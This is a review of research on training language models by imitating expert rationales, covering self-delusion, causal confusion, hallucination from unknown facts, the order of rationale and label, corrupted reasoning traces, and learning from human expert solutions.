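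*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls the patient's appearance privileged information, a variable that the expert can observe but the imitator can't. The records show what happens when the expert acts, which can differ substantially from what happens when the imitator acts (*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, 2026).

A model that imitates these records perfectly admits half of such patients, at random. It then gives the chance of a heart attack as 80 percent if it wrote "admit" and 10 percent if it wrote "send home", as if someone who had seen the patient had made the decision. The right figure is 45 percent in both cases, because the model's choice contains no information about the patient.

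Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion and boil it down to two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator that doesn't know opens either box with probability one half, and then predicts a prize with certainty. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the imitator observes afterwards. The imitator's estimate of the hidden fact is

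$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ belongs there when the expert chose the action, since the expert's choice reveals something about $\theta$. When the imitator chose it, the factor should drop out:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation $\text{do}(a)$ marks an action that the imitator took itself, without knowing $\theta$.

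A simulation with a five-armed slot machine shows how persistent the error can be. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and loses. The loss should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by three. But the imitator also treats its own pull as the expert's, which multiplies the same odds by six. So every losing pull doubles the odds in favour of arm 3. In one 20-round run where arm 1 was the best, the imitator pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times in all. It settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show. With the corrected formula, all three runs ended on the best arm.

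More demonstrations don't help, because they all leave out the same hidden information. Ortega and colleagues propose that the expert instead say what they would do after each of the learner's own actions, much as in DAgger. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for plain imitation doesn't cover this case, because hidden information violates its realizability condition. The problem mostly disappears when the text reveals the hidden fact or when nothing is hidden, as in most mathematics problems, where the expert and the model read the same question.

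If a doctor's observation, such as "he looked grey and was sweating", appears only in the rationale, the model learns to write such sentences about patients nobody has examined. Including the observation in the case description lets the model use it as evidence.

### When more information makes imitation worse

An imitator can also go wrong by using information it does have. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving model trained on camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. This fails on the road because the light doesn't come on until the model brakes. A model trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the pedestrians in front of the car, and drives well.

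They found the same pattern in experiments. When they printed the player's previous move on the screen of the Atari game Pong, the imitator predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it hadn't trained on, but played worse. They also reproduce results from a driving simulator, where a model that could see the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that couldn't, but covered only a little over half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions.

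In the physician's records, an urgent blood test could play the same role as the brake light. Physicians order the test because they suspect a heart attack, so a model trained on records that include the order can predict the diagnosis very well on old cases. But the order won't be there when the model has to decide whether a patient needs the test. Testing on held-out expert records would not reveal this fault, and would even favour the faulty model, because those records also include the order.

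De Haan and colleagues looked for the true causes by training a network that could switch between many candidate sets. They then picked the best set either by letting the network act or by asking the expert about the cases where the candidates disagreed most, which took far fewer questions than DAgger. Seven years later, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls this family of failures a "standing hazard" of imitation and notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another. Nearly all of this evidence comes from games, cars and robots, so it's unclear how often written rationales cause the same problem.

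### Facts the model never learned

The hidden information can also be a fact that the expert knows but the model didn't absorb in pretraining. Copying an answer that depends on such a fact may teach the model something other than the fact. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. In The Decoder's account, his example is a question asking for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the base model has the answer (*Solo*) stored, fine-tuning on it teaches the model to give answers it has stored. If not, fine-tuning teaches the model to make answers up. The people who write the answers can't tell which behavior they are teaching, because they don't know which facts the model has stored. Schulman thought that SFT could teach a model to express uncertainty, but that teaching it when to do so would take reinforcement learning. Leo Gao had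 made a similar point in 2021, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on one of Google's PaLM 2 models. They asked the base model each factual question many times, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned it on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had not reduced its accuracy on other factual questions. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and that accuracy had fallen.

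| Facts used for fine-tuning | Test accuracy, training stopped early | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Base model sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Base model never right (unknown) | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The accuracy of the model trained on unknown facts fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent on questions that the base model had always answered correctly, but rose by a few points on questions that the base model had rarely or never got right. Training on facts that the base model got right only some of the time gave the best results, which fits the view that fine-tuning mostly makes existing knowledge easier to retrieve.

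A later test suggests a different cause from Schulman's. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen and Llama models, where accuracy on known facts outside the training set dropped by about 15 points. They then taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in, giving some places realistic names, like "Bergadena", and others random codes. If the harm came from learning to answer without knowing, names and codes should do equal harm. With a million invented facts, accuracy fell by 39 points for realistic names and by no more than 4 for codes. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece apparently disturbs what the model has stored about real places that it represents in a similar way, such as Milan. Penalising the model for drifting from its own earlier predictions reduced the 15-point drop to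 about 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

This doesn't refute Schulman, though. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right, and his worry was about questions it could never answer. On those, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a study in which fine-tuned models imitated the answers that their training data gave to unknown questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) offers a rival explanation, attributing much of the problem to tests that penalise a model for expressing uncertainty and so reward guessing. Whichever mechanism matters most, expert rationales contain many specialised facts and are a risky way to teach them.

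### Copying someone who is still learning

Experts also keep learning, and their writing doesn't include the process that changes them. In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitation can't teach a model to learn in this way. Suppose a model is trained on a recording of a simple program learning the Atari game Breakout, from random moves to skilled play, over a million rounds of practice. The program improves because an algorithm keeps changing its weights, but the model's weights stay fixed once its training ends. To continue the imitation, the model would have to work out, using only its temporary internal activity, what millions of further changes would do to the program. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to do that is to run the learning algorithm itself, in which case the learning comes from the algorithm rather than from imitation. People are like the program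 because learning changes the brain. So a model trained on an expert's writing might pick up what she knew when she wrote it, but not her ability to master a new subject.

In the discussion that followed, one reader replied that the model could write notes to itself, such as where to look first when it next meets a certain kind of bug, and reread them later. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The ideas build on one another (understanding eigenvectors requires matrix multiplication, which requires matrices), and for every token the model has to interpret the whole prompt again with the same weights and a limited number of processing steps. It would have the same trouble understanding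 its own notes. A student with the same books would need weeks, but by the end her brain would have changed and she would understand them. Sending her notes back to her earlier self wouldn't save her much of that work.

The reader wasn't persuaded, arguing that each note feeds the result of one round of processing into the start of the next, so understanding could build up over many notes, and that reinforcement learning might train a model to write notes it can absorb quickly. Another commenter objected that the limit, if it exists, comes from the transformer, the standard design for language models, and not from imitation. Byrnes also accepts that a system that keeps updating its own weights would be learning in his sense, which narrows his claim.

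Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. His supporting evidence, such as mathematicians' impression that models weren't producing new conceptual frameworks, concerned the models of early 2026. A commenter had cited a paper in which an imitator seemed to outperform the learning program it copied, but the imitator had probably seen later and better play than the paper's graph showed. As a much easier test than the linear algebra experiment, Byrnes suggested ending the recording well before the teacher reaches its best, then checking whether the imitator keeps improving beyond anything it has seen.

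## Controlled tests of adding a rationale to an answer

Researchers can measure what rationales add by training copies of one model on the same questions and answers, varying only the rationales, and comparing the results. Most of these experiments use rationales from a larger language model because human explanations are expensive to collect. They are therefore better evidence about whether training on rationales helps than about whether experts' rationales help.

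### Reasons as a second task

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write rationales for four sets of questions. They then trained much smaller models on two separate tasks, which a prefix on the question told apart. One was to output the answer (the label) and the other was to output the reasons. The loss was a weighted sum,

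$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$$

so the reasons could shape the model's parameters, but the model didn't have to write any before answering. On ANLI, a set of difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another, accuracy rose from 43.6 percent with labels alone to 49.6 percent. On an easier set of the same kind, an eighth of the data was enough to beat ordinary fine-tuning on all of it.

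The gain depended on training the model to produce the label and the rationale as separate tasks. When Hsieh and colleagues put both into one sequence, as most fine-tuning data does, accuracy on ANLI was 43.5 percent, no better than with labels alone. On commonsense questions, accuracy was 61.4 percent, slightly below the 62.2 percent with labels alone.

Training on rationales can also improve a model's reasoning without making its final answers more accurate. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on school-level problems. One version learned from solutions written by people. The other was given only five such solutions, then trained repeatedly on its own attempts that had reached the right answer. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 22.3 and 23.5 percent.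 But when human raters read solutions with correct answers, they found mistakes in 11.4 percent of the first model's solutions and 19.8 percent of the second's. The raters often disagreed, however, and the reported ranges for the two figures overlap. The best system in the study combined human solutions with reinforcement learning and a reward model, which reduced the rate of flawed reasoning to 3.4 percent.

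### Predicting dementia with and without reasons

The largest test of the usual format comes from medicine. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from a person's health history whether they would develop Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. Their data, from the British health study UK Biobank, covered 42,566 participants, of whom 8,802 developed dementia and 33,764 were controls matched by sex and age. A history could include any of 1,167 features, such as a stroke at 73 or a low score on a memory test, but the average participant had only 17.7.

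Su and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the correct label and told it to write a rationale for that label using only evidence in the record. They then trained models on the label alone, on a free-form rationale followed by the label, or on a three-step rationale followed by the label. They tested all 504 combinations of these three formats, three dataset sizes, four learning rates, two Qwen base models and seven ways of sampling the output.

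The main performance measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who later developed dementia gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen control. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The average was 0.734 with labels only, 0.604 with free-form rationales and 0.592 with three-step rationales. The best rationale configuration scored 0.698, below the label-only median of 0.755. More data widened the gap between labels only and free-form rationales. Going from about 1,500 to 15,300 training examples raised the label-only average by 0.065 and the free-form average by 0.030.

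The best label-only model also made better yes-or-no predictions than the best free-form model. Of the 853 people in the test set, 189 developed dementia. The label-only model flagged 117 people, 91 of whom developed dementia. The free-form model flagged 163, of whom 77 did. It had started to treat signs of generally poor health, such as retinal disorders and ulcers, as signs of dementia.

A clinical expert reviewed a sample of the rationales and found them medically accurate and faithful to the records, which makes bad rationales a less likely explanation. Su and colleagues also put five worked examples with rationales into the prompts of models they had not fine-tuned, and the average ROC-AUC rose from 0.552 to 0.648. They take this as evidence that the rationales contain useful information, but the evidence is weak because they didn't test the same five examples without rationales. The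 examples alone might have improved the score.

In a smaller experiment on heart disease and stroke, training on labels only also did better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.669 compared with 0.632 with rationales first. At the standard cut-off, however, the model trained on rationales identified 12 percent of future cases and the label-only model 3 percent.

### Why the order matters

Su and colleagues then moved the label in front of the rationale and changed nothing else. ROC-AUC rose from 0.738 to 0.814 with one base model and from 0.676 to 0.788 with the other. Both results were slightly better than training on labels alone. A long rationale makes up nearly all of the loss in either order, so the label's small share of the loss can't alone explain the lower scores with the rationale first.

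Their explanation is that GPT-5.4 had the answer when it wrote the rationales. During training, a model that has read "cerebrovascular disease in the early 70s makes near-term risk high" can predict the label almost without the patient's record. In use, the model writes that sentence itself, without access to the outcome, and then relies on it as if it had been written with that access. Ortega and colleagues described the same error as self-delusion, in which an imitator treats its own choice as evidence from someone better informed. When the label comes first, the model has to predict it from the record.

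Writing the rationale first also makes the risk scores less fine-grained. A label-only model can score a patient whose record implies a 30 percent risk of dementia above one at 10 percent and below one at 60. A model trained on these rationales first has to write that dementia is likely or that it isn't, and its score afterwards will mostly reflect that conclusion. ROC-AUC depends on how patients are ranked, so this probably explains some of the fall.

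Giving the rationale writer the correct answer isn't always harmful, however. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) also did this in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, using commonsense questions. They trained three small models on three datasets and found that rationales before the label beat labels alone in all nine combinations, and rationales after the label did better still. One question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could throw a baseball faster. The reason (bodybuilders are usually stronger) follows from the question, and a model can learn to produce it without knowing the answer. By contrast, nothing in a health record settles whether someone will develop dementia, so a confident explanation has to rely on already knowing the outcome.

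For harder problems, the evidence supports Su and colleagues. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reasoning written to reach a known answer cut accuracy by up to 27 points on the hardest problems. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) calls such text "misleading explanations that merely justify precommitted answers". Reasons given for ethical choices may carry the same risk if their writers start with a verdict.

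A rationale that comes after the answer can improve accuracy only by changing the model's parameters during training, because the model has already produced its answer when it writes the rationale. Alderete and colleagues tested the effect of such rationales by training a 400-million-parameter model to judge whether a prompt is safe. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Adding a one-sentence reason after the verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points, while adding an empty sentence of the same length did not improve it.

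A rationale that follows the label doesn't have to make sense as an argument. When Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words of these rationales, GPT-2's accuracy on one dataset fell only from 70.9 to 69.6 percent. A handful of key words from each rationale worked as well as the full text. These rationales seem to teach the model which ideas connect the question to the answer. Shuffling rationales that came before the label cut the same model's accuracy from 67.2 to 34.6 percent, because the model then had to write scrambled text and base its answer on that text.

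### Damaging the reasoning on purpose

Longer reasoning traces contain more material that researchers can deliberately damage. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,618 traces in which a reasoning model had correctly solved a mathematics problem. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on damaged versions of these traces and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

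| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (model before fine-tuning) | 56.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Half of all digits randomised | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
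| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues concluded that structure matters and that the content of individual steps matters little. The first claim is well supported. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92 percent of its responses with a phrase like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although it had nothing to reconsider yet. It had learned the phrasing of careful reasoning, but its accuracy was no higher than before training.

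The second half is an overstatement. Undamaged traces raised accuracy by only 9.6 points, so the 3.2-point drop with wrong answers removes a third of the benefit, and the 4.3-point drop with 70 percent of digits randomised removes nearly half. The collapse at 100 percent also suggests that the correct digits still helped. When 70 percent of digits are random, the right digit still appears 37 percent of the time (30 percent left alone, plus 7 percent right by luck), while each wrong digit appears 7 percent of the time. The right digit is still by far the most likely, so a model can learn it, just as an imitator of error-prone chess players can learn good moves. When all digits are random, every digit is equally likely, so the model can't learn which one is right.

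Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further in *Beyond Semantics*, testing traces that had no connection to the problem. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. The traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing each cell it considered and the estimated length of a path through it, so a program could check every step of a model's trace. They trained one model on paths alone, one on the correct log followed by the path, and one on a log from a different maze followed by the correct path.

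On new mazes of the same type, the model trained on paths alone solved 10.0 percent, the one trained with correct logs solved 79.9 percent, and the one trained with swapped logs solved 83.3 percent. In a second pair of models, trained on open, cave-like mazes, the one with correct logs solved 56.2 percent and the one with swapped logs solved 89.1 percent. The models trained on swapped logs never produced a valid log for the maze they were given, so their logs can't have helped by recording how to solve it.

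It's less clear what the swapped logs did contribute. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that intermediate tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that their meaning in English is a poor guide to what they do. Writing a log might then let the model do more computation before it answers. But extra tokens aren't enough in every task. When Wadhwa and colleagues put meaningless filler before the label, accuracy improved somewhat but never reached the level achieved with real rationales. The swapped logs may also have taught the model general facts about mazes, such as which cells are neighbours.

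Mixing the two kinds of log was worse than using either alone. As Valmeekam and colleagues increased the share of swapped logs, accuracy first fell and then recovered, and they infer that consistency matters more than correctness. Perhaps a model trained entirely on swapped logs learns to ignore their content, while a model trained on a mixture doesn't learn when to use them. This might also explain why foreign steps did so much damage in the experiment by Li and colleagues, whose model had learned in earlier training to base its answers on the preceding text.

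Training on correct logs did teach the model some of the procedure. When this model solved an ordinary maze, its log was valid in 97.7 percent of cases, even though a single wrong step would have made it invalid. The procedure was less reliable on harder mazes. In a related experiment with a smaller training set, accuracy was 67.8 percent on mazes as hard as the training examples but 16.2 percent on the hardest ones, where only about half of the correct answers came with a valid log. Reinforcement learning did not reliably fix this. In the cave-trained model, it raised accuracy on one maze type from 40.8 to 63.7 percent, but the share of correct answers with valid logs fell from 89.0 to 52.1 percent.

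Whether a model uses the reasons it writes therefore seems to depend on whether those reasons helped predict the answer during training. In the dementia study they predicted it too well, and the model relied on them when it shouldn't have. The reasons in the swapped mazes didn't help predict the answer, and the model did better without relying on them. A fluent explanation looks the same in both cases, so reading it won't reveal how much it influenced the answer.

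### Training a reasoning model on answers alone

The reverse experiment starts with a model that already writes long reasoning traces and fine-tunes it on data that has none. Such fine-tuning is common because most companies' own datasets contain only questions and finished answers. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions, each with a short explanation and an answer but no separate reasoning trace.

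In two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, reasoning traces disappeared completely on new chemistry questions. Accuracy kept rising, to between 50 and 57 percent, so anyone who looked only at the score would have thought that the training was going well. The cost showed up in a different subject. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace for only 60 percent of problems, and its accuracy fell to 80 percent. When it did write a trace, it was right 98 percent of the time, which implies about 53 percent for the remaining problems. The model could apparently still reason but had become less likely to start. (The problems without a trace may also have been harder.)

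A small choice in formatting the training data had large effects. These models mark off their reasoning with a pair of tags. If the training data has no reasoning, a developer can leave the tags out or include them empty. Llama-R1-8B still wrote valid reasoning traces for 71 percent of chemistry questions after training with empty tags, but for none after training without tags. Qwen3-8B kept more of its reasoning when the tags were left out, even though empty tags are its default.

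Empty reasoning tags do harm because the SFT loss includes them in the target, so the model learns to close its reasoning as soon as it opens it. Loss masking excludes the tags from the loss, as developers usually do with the question's tokens. The empty block stays in the model's context, so the model still learns to answer after it but is no longer trained to write one.

For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, masking kept reasoning traces almost intact on mathematics and code and preserved many of them on chemistry. However, Qwen3-8B learned less chemistry, peaking at 44 to 47 percent. The case for masking is weaker for the other two models. Twist and colleagues found that Llama-R1-8B wrote valid traces for 54 to 62 percent of chemistry questions with masking, fewer than with unmasked empty tags. Olmo-3-7B wrote valid traces for 53 to 69 percent of mathematics problems with masking and 80 percent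 without it. Adding traces from a stronger model worked very well for Llama-R1-8B but left Olmo-3-7B with complete traces for only 22 percent of mathematics problems, because it tended to stop before finishing them.

All of these figures come from samples of 256 questions, and a trace counts as "valid" if it is complete and non-empty. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can make a model stop writing out its reasoning. It does not show that the remaining traces are sound or that the answers depend on them.

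### Which tasks benefit

Three of the studies tried both orders on the same data, and they disagree about whether a rationale helps at all:

| Task | Label only | Rationale first | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (Wadhwa and colleagues, average accuracy) | 64.9% | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| Dementia prediction (Su and colleagues, ROC-AUC, Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Language understanding (Shi and colleagues, average accuracy, smallest model) | 73.4% | 61.3% | 68.1% |

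The last row comes from *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, in which Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) collected 252,507 rationales for Chinese-language tasks such as identifying a text's topic or its author's stance. Readers usually solve such tasks by spotting a key phrase, so there are few steps to write down, and adding rationales lowered accuracy whether they came before or after the label. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, because a long rationale contributes far more to it than a label of a few tokens. When they calculated separate losses for the rationale and the label and added them, much as Hsieh and colleagues had done, accuracy rose to 77.0 percent, above the label-only result. The label's small share of the loss can therefore matter, though it doesn't explain the dementia results.

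Rationales are most useful when the steps produce the answer, as in arithmetic or a search through a maze. They help least with quick classifications, and they can do serious harm when the outcome depends partly on chance and the writer already knew it. Judgement tasks don't clearly belong to either group. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), models judged whether images were persuasive. Training with rationales gave the best accuracy for three of the four models and was competitive for the fourth. Models trained only on labels lost 5.5 to 9.4 points when prompted to give reasons first, so they had not learned usable reasons from the labels alone.

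Whether adding a rationale helps also depends on how success is measured. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared fine-tuning on the winning moves of game puzzles with fine-tuning on reasoning traces followed by the moves. Moves alone gave a better pass@1 at every model size, but in the larger models, traces gave the best pass@16, especially on harder puzzles. The traces seem to have widened the range of solutions the model could find while making its first attempt less reliable.

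Few of these experiments tested whether the benefit carries over to new tasks or unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and those that did gave mixed results. Shi and colleagues found that adding rationales to training on several tasks improved a model's performance on tasks it had never seen, enough to match models ten times larger. In the prompt-safety study by Alderete and colleagues, adding a reason after the verdict helped on familiar kinds of prompt. But all of their trained models, including those that had learned to give reasons, wrongly flagged 27 to 66 percent of prompts that only looked harmful, compared with 2 to 3 percent for a larger model without this training.

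## Training on solutions written by human experts

Training a model on reasoning that people wrote is the most direct test of whether imitation transfers expertise, and the results depend heavily on the model. In 2021, a model trained on people's worked solutions to school problems scored four times as high as one trained to give only the answers. In 2026, training a newer model on worked solutions to much harder problems made it worse at mathematics.

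### School problems with every step written out

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems, such as working out how many sodas are left over after a party. Each problem takes two to eight steps of arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Hired problem writers, rather than mathematicians, wrote the solutions. They were told to explain as much of their work as possible in their own style, so the solutions omit few of the steps that experts leave out when writing for one another.

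The researchers fine-tuned models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on 7,500 of the problems. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the test problems when it wrote out a solution first, but only 5.2 percent when they trained it to give the answer directly. Even 20.6 percent was low for such easy problems. Extrapolating from models of different sizes, they estimated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to reach 80 percent this way, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3.

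Over 100 passes through the same solutions, the model's accuracy with one attempt per problem rose fairly steadily. But its pass@100, the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts, peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to overconfidence, since a model that has seen the same solutions many times concentrates on a few ways of answering.

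"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" got much more out of its data by also training a verifier, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. The researchers stopped training the solver after two passes through the data, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained the verifier on these solutions, marked right or wrong by their final answers. On each test problem, the solver wrote 100 solutions and the system submitted the one that the verifier scored highest. This raised accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. However, the verifier probably relied on rough cues rather than checking the logic carefully, since a small verifier worked well with a large solver. Accuracy also started to fall with more than 400 candidates, perhaps because the larger samples included more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

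*TinyGSM* (2023) used the human-written data only for the verifier. Training on Python solutions written by GPT-3.5 raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 44.6 to 68.2 percent. Adding a verifier trained with the roughly 7,000 original training questions raised it to 81.5 percent. The model was millions of times smaller than the 2021 extrapolation implied was needed.

### Skipped steps and forced steps

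GPT-3 had no consistent method for solving problems, so even plain written solutions gave it one to follow. Newer models have already learned a method in post-training. Mendes and colleagues asked whether expert solutions can still teach such a model to solve problems it otherwise can't.

The first dataset was drawn from 903 past AIME problems and contains the 417 that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed in all 32 attempts. Official solutions are hard to find, so the dataset uses solutions written by members of an online problem-solving community, often several for one problem. The second dataset contains 669 proof problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and similar contests, with solutions by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. Ordinary RLVR can't use these problems, because a proof has no final answer for a program to check.

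Plain SFT on the community solutions taught Qwen2.5 those solutions but not how to solve similar problems. Its scores on the training problems were among the highest of any method tested, but it did worse on new problems than it had before SFT.

They blame the gaps in expert solutions, which they call didactic shortcuts. In one geometry solution, the writer uses the fact that an angle is acute without proving it. A model may need several lines to establish such a fact, or to find the 33, 20 and 6 in the counting problem, but SFT trains it to write them immediately. On a new problem, it then skips the steps it needs and has no other way to find the facts.

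Asking a language model to fill in the missing steps creates a different problem, because a model that can see the solution can force its steps to reach the known answer. In an example from the paper, the model derives a result with an irrational part and then ignores that part to match the answer. The paper calls such forced steps rationalisation shortcuts. On the counting problem, a model might reach 47 and add "correcting for the overlap gives 41" without saying why the overlap has to come off again. A reader could reconstruct the sound step that the expert left out, but this step has no justification behind it, and SFT trains a model to imitate both solutions equally.

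### Rewriting the solution in the model's own manner

Their method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), has the model rewrite each expert solution in its own manner and then learn from the rewritten version. It uses the same model in three roles, which differ in what the prompt contains:

- The student sees only the problem.
- The teacher also sees the expert's solution.
- The "negative reference" sees the problem and a bare list of results from the solution. For the counting problem, the list would be the answer, 41, and the numbers 33, 20, 2 and 6.

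For Qwen2.5, the teacher writes the new solution alone. It is prompted to work as if solving the problem for the first time, to derive every intermediate result, and never to mention the solution it was given. The rewritten solutions are about four times as long as the originals.

This didn't work as well for Qwen3, a model that writes long reasoning traces. Its teacher kept referring to the expert's solution and corrected itself less than usual, since it already knew what was right. Mendes and colleagues therefore had student and teacher write the trace together. The student proposes each token, and the token stays if the teacher gives it a probability of at least 0.8. Otherwise the teacher chooses. They describe this as preserving the student's natural flow, but the student has less influence than that suggests. Only one token at a time can have a probability of 0.8 or more, so the student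 can only ever contribute the token that the teacher was most likely to choose anyway. The procedure did help Qwen3-8B, though, while slightly lowering Qwen2.5's scores. (They also cut Qwen3's traces off after 256 tokens, because full traces can run to tens of thousands.)

The student then trains on the rewritten solutions with a contrastive loss, which pulls it towards the teacher and pushes it away from the negative reference:

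$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \Big[ D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}) - \gamma \, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{neg}}) \Big]$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the rewritten solution. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The negative reference has the results but not the reasoning between them, so it tends to jump from one result to the next. Training the student to differ from it should discourage such jumps.

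With $\gamma = 0.1$, the value they used, the effect is small. Suppose the teacher assigns 50 percent probability each to a token that begins a derivation and one that jumps to the next result, while the negative reference assigns 90 percent to the jump. The loss is then lowest when the student assigns 56 percent to the derivation token.

Its effect on scores was also modest. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard competition problems, the untrained model solved 41 within 128 attempts. Training it only to match the teacher, a version of the model that could see the expert's solution, raised this to 44, and adding the push raised it to 46. So most of the gain on this test came from imitating the teacher. The contrastive loss beat the ordinary SFT loss more clearly, on both pass@1 and pass@128 across the mathematics tests.

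### More problems within reach, but no better first attempt

The abstract reports gains of up to 31 percent in pass@128. The exact results for Qwen2.5, trained on the 417 competition problems, show smaller gains and no consistent improvement in pass@1:

| Test | pass@1 before | pass@1 after DAIL | pass@128 before | pass@128 after DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems) | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
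| BeyondAIME (100 problems) | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (60 problems) | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |

On AIME, the trained model is behind until it gets about eight attempts. At 128 attempts, it solves seven more of the 60 problems, though luck may account for some of them. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right answer 12 percent of the time, and a model that varies its answers more will guess right more often. Lucky guesses are much less likely on BeyondAIME, whose answers have no upper limit, and there the gain was five problems.

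A comparison in the same paper suggests that the model benefited from the expert's reasoning, not only from the final answers. When the model was given only the final answer, wrote its own justification and trained on that (a method called STaR), it performed worse on new problems than the untrained model. Reinforcement learning on the same 417 problems left pass@128 within two points of the untrained model's on all three tests.

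Still, a person who asks the trained model a question once is no more likely to get a correct answer. The gain helps only someone who can sample many answers and pick out the right one, for example with a verifier. Mendes and colleagues accept this trade-off, arguing that first attempts at such hard problems nearly always fail anyway.

Training Qwen3 on Chen's proofs mainly made its reasoning more efficient. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it answer. The trained model's pass@128 was about the same as the untrained model's with twice as many tokens. They attribute this to the directness of expert solutions, which may have taught the model to avoid circular reasoning. But all of these limits are far below what a reasoning model can use without a cap, and the training traces were only 256 tokens long, so the model may partly have learned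 to answer after less reasoning.

Evidence of transfer to another subject is weak. On the GPQA-Diamond science test, Qwen2.5's pass@1 rose from 34.1 to 35.1 percent, or about two questions out of 198. Qwen3's rose by less than a point at three of the four token limits and fell slightly at the longest. Its pass@128 rose by 1.4 to 3.1 points, but that figure means little on a multiple-choice test. These results show that training on mathematics did not seriously damage the models' performance in science, even though plain SFT did much harm within mathematics itself.

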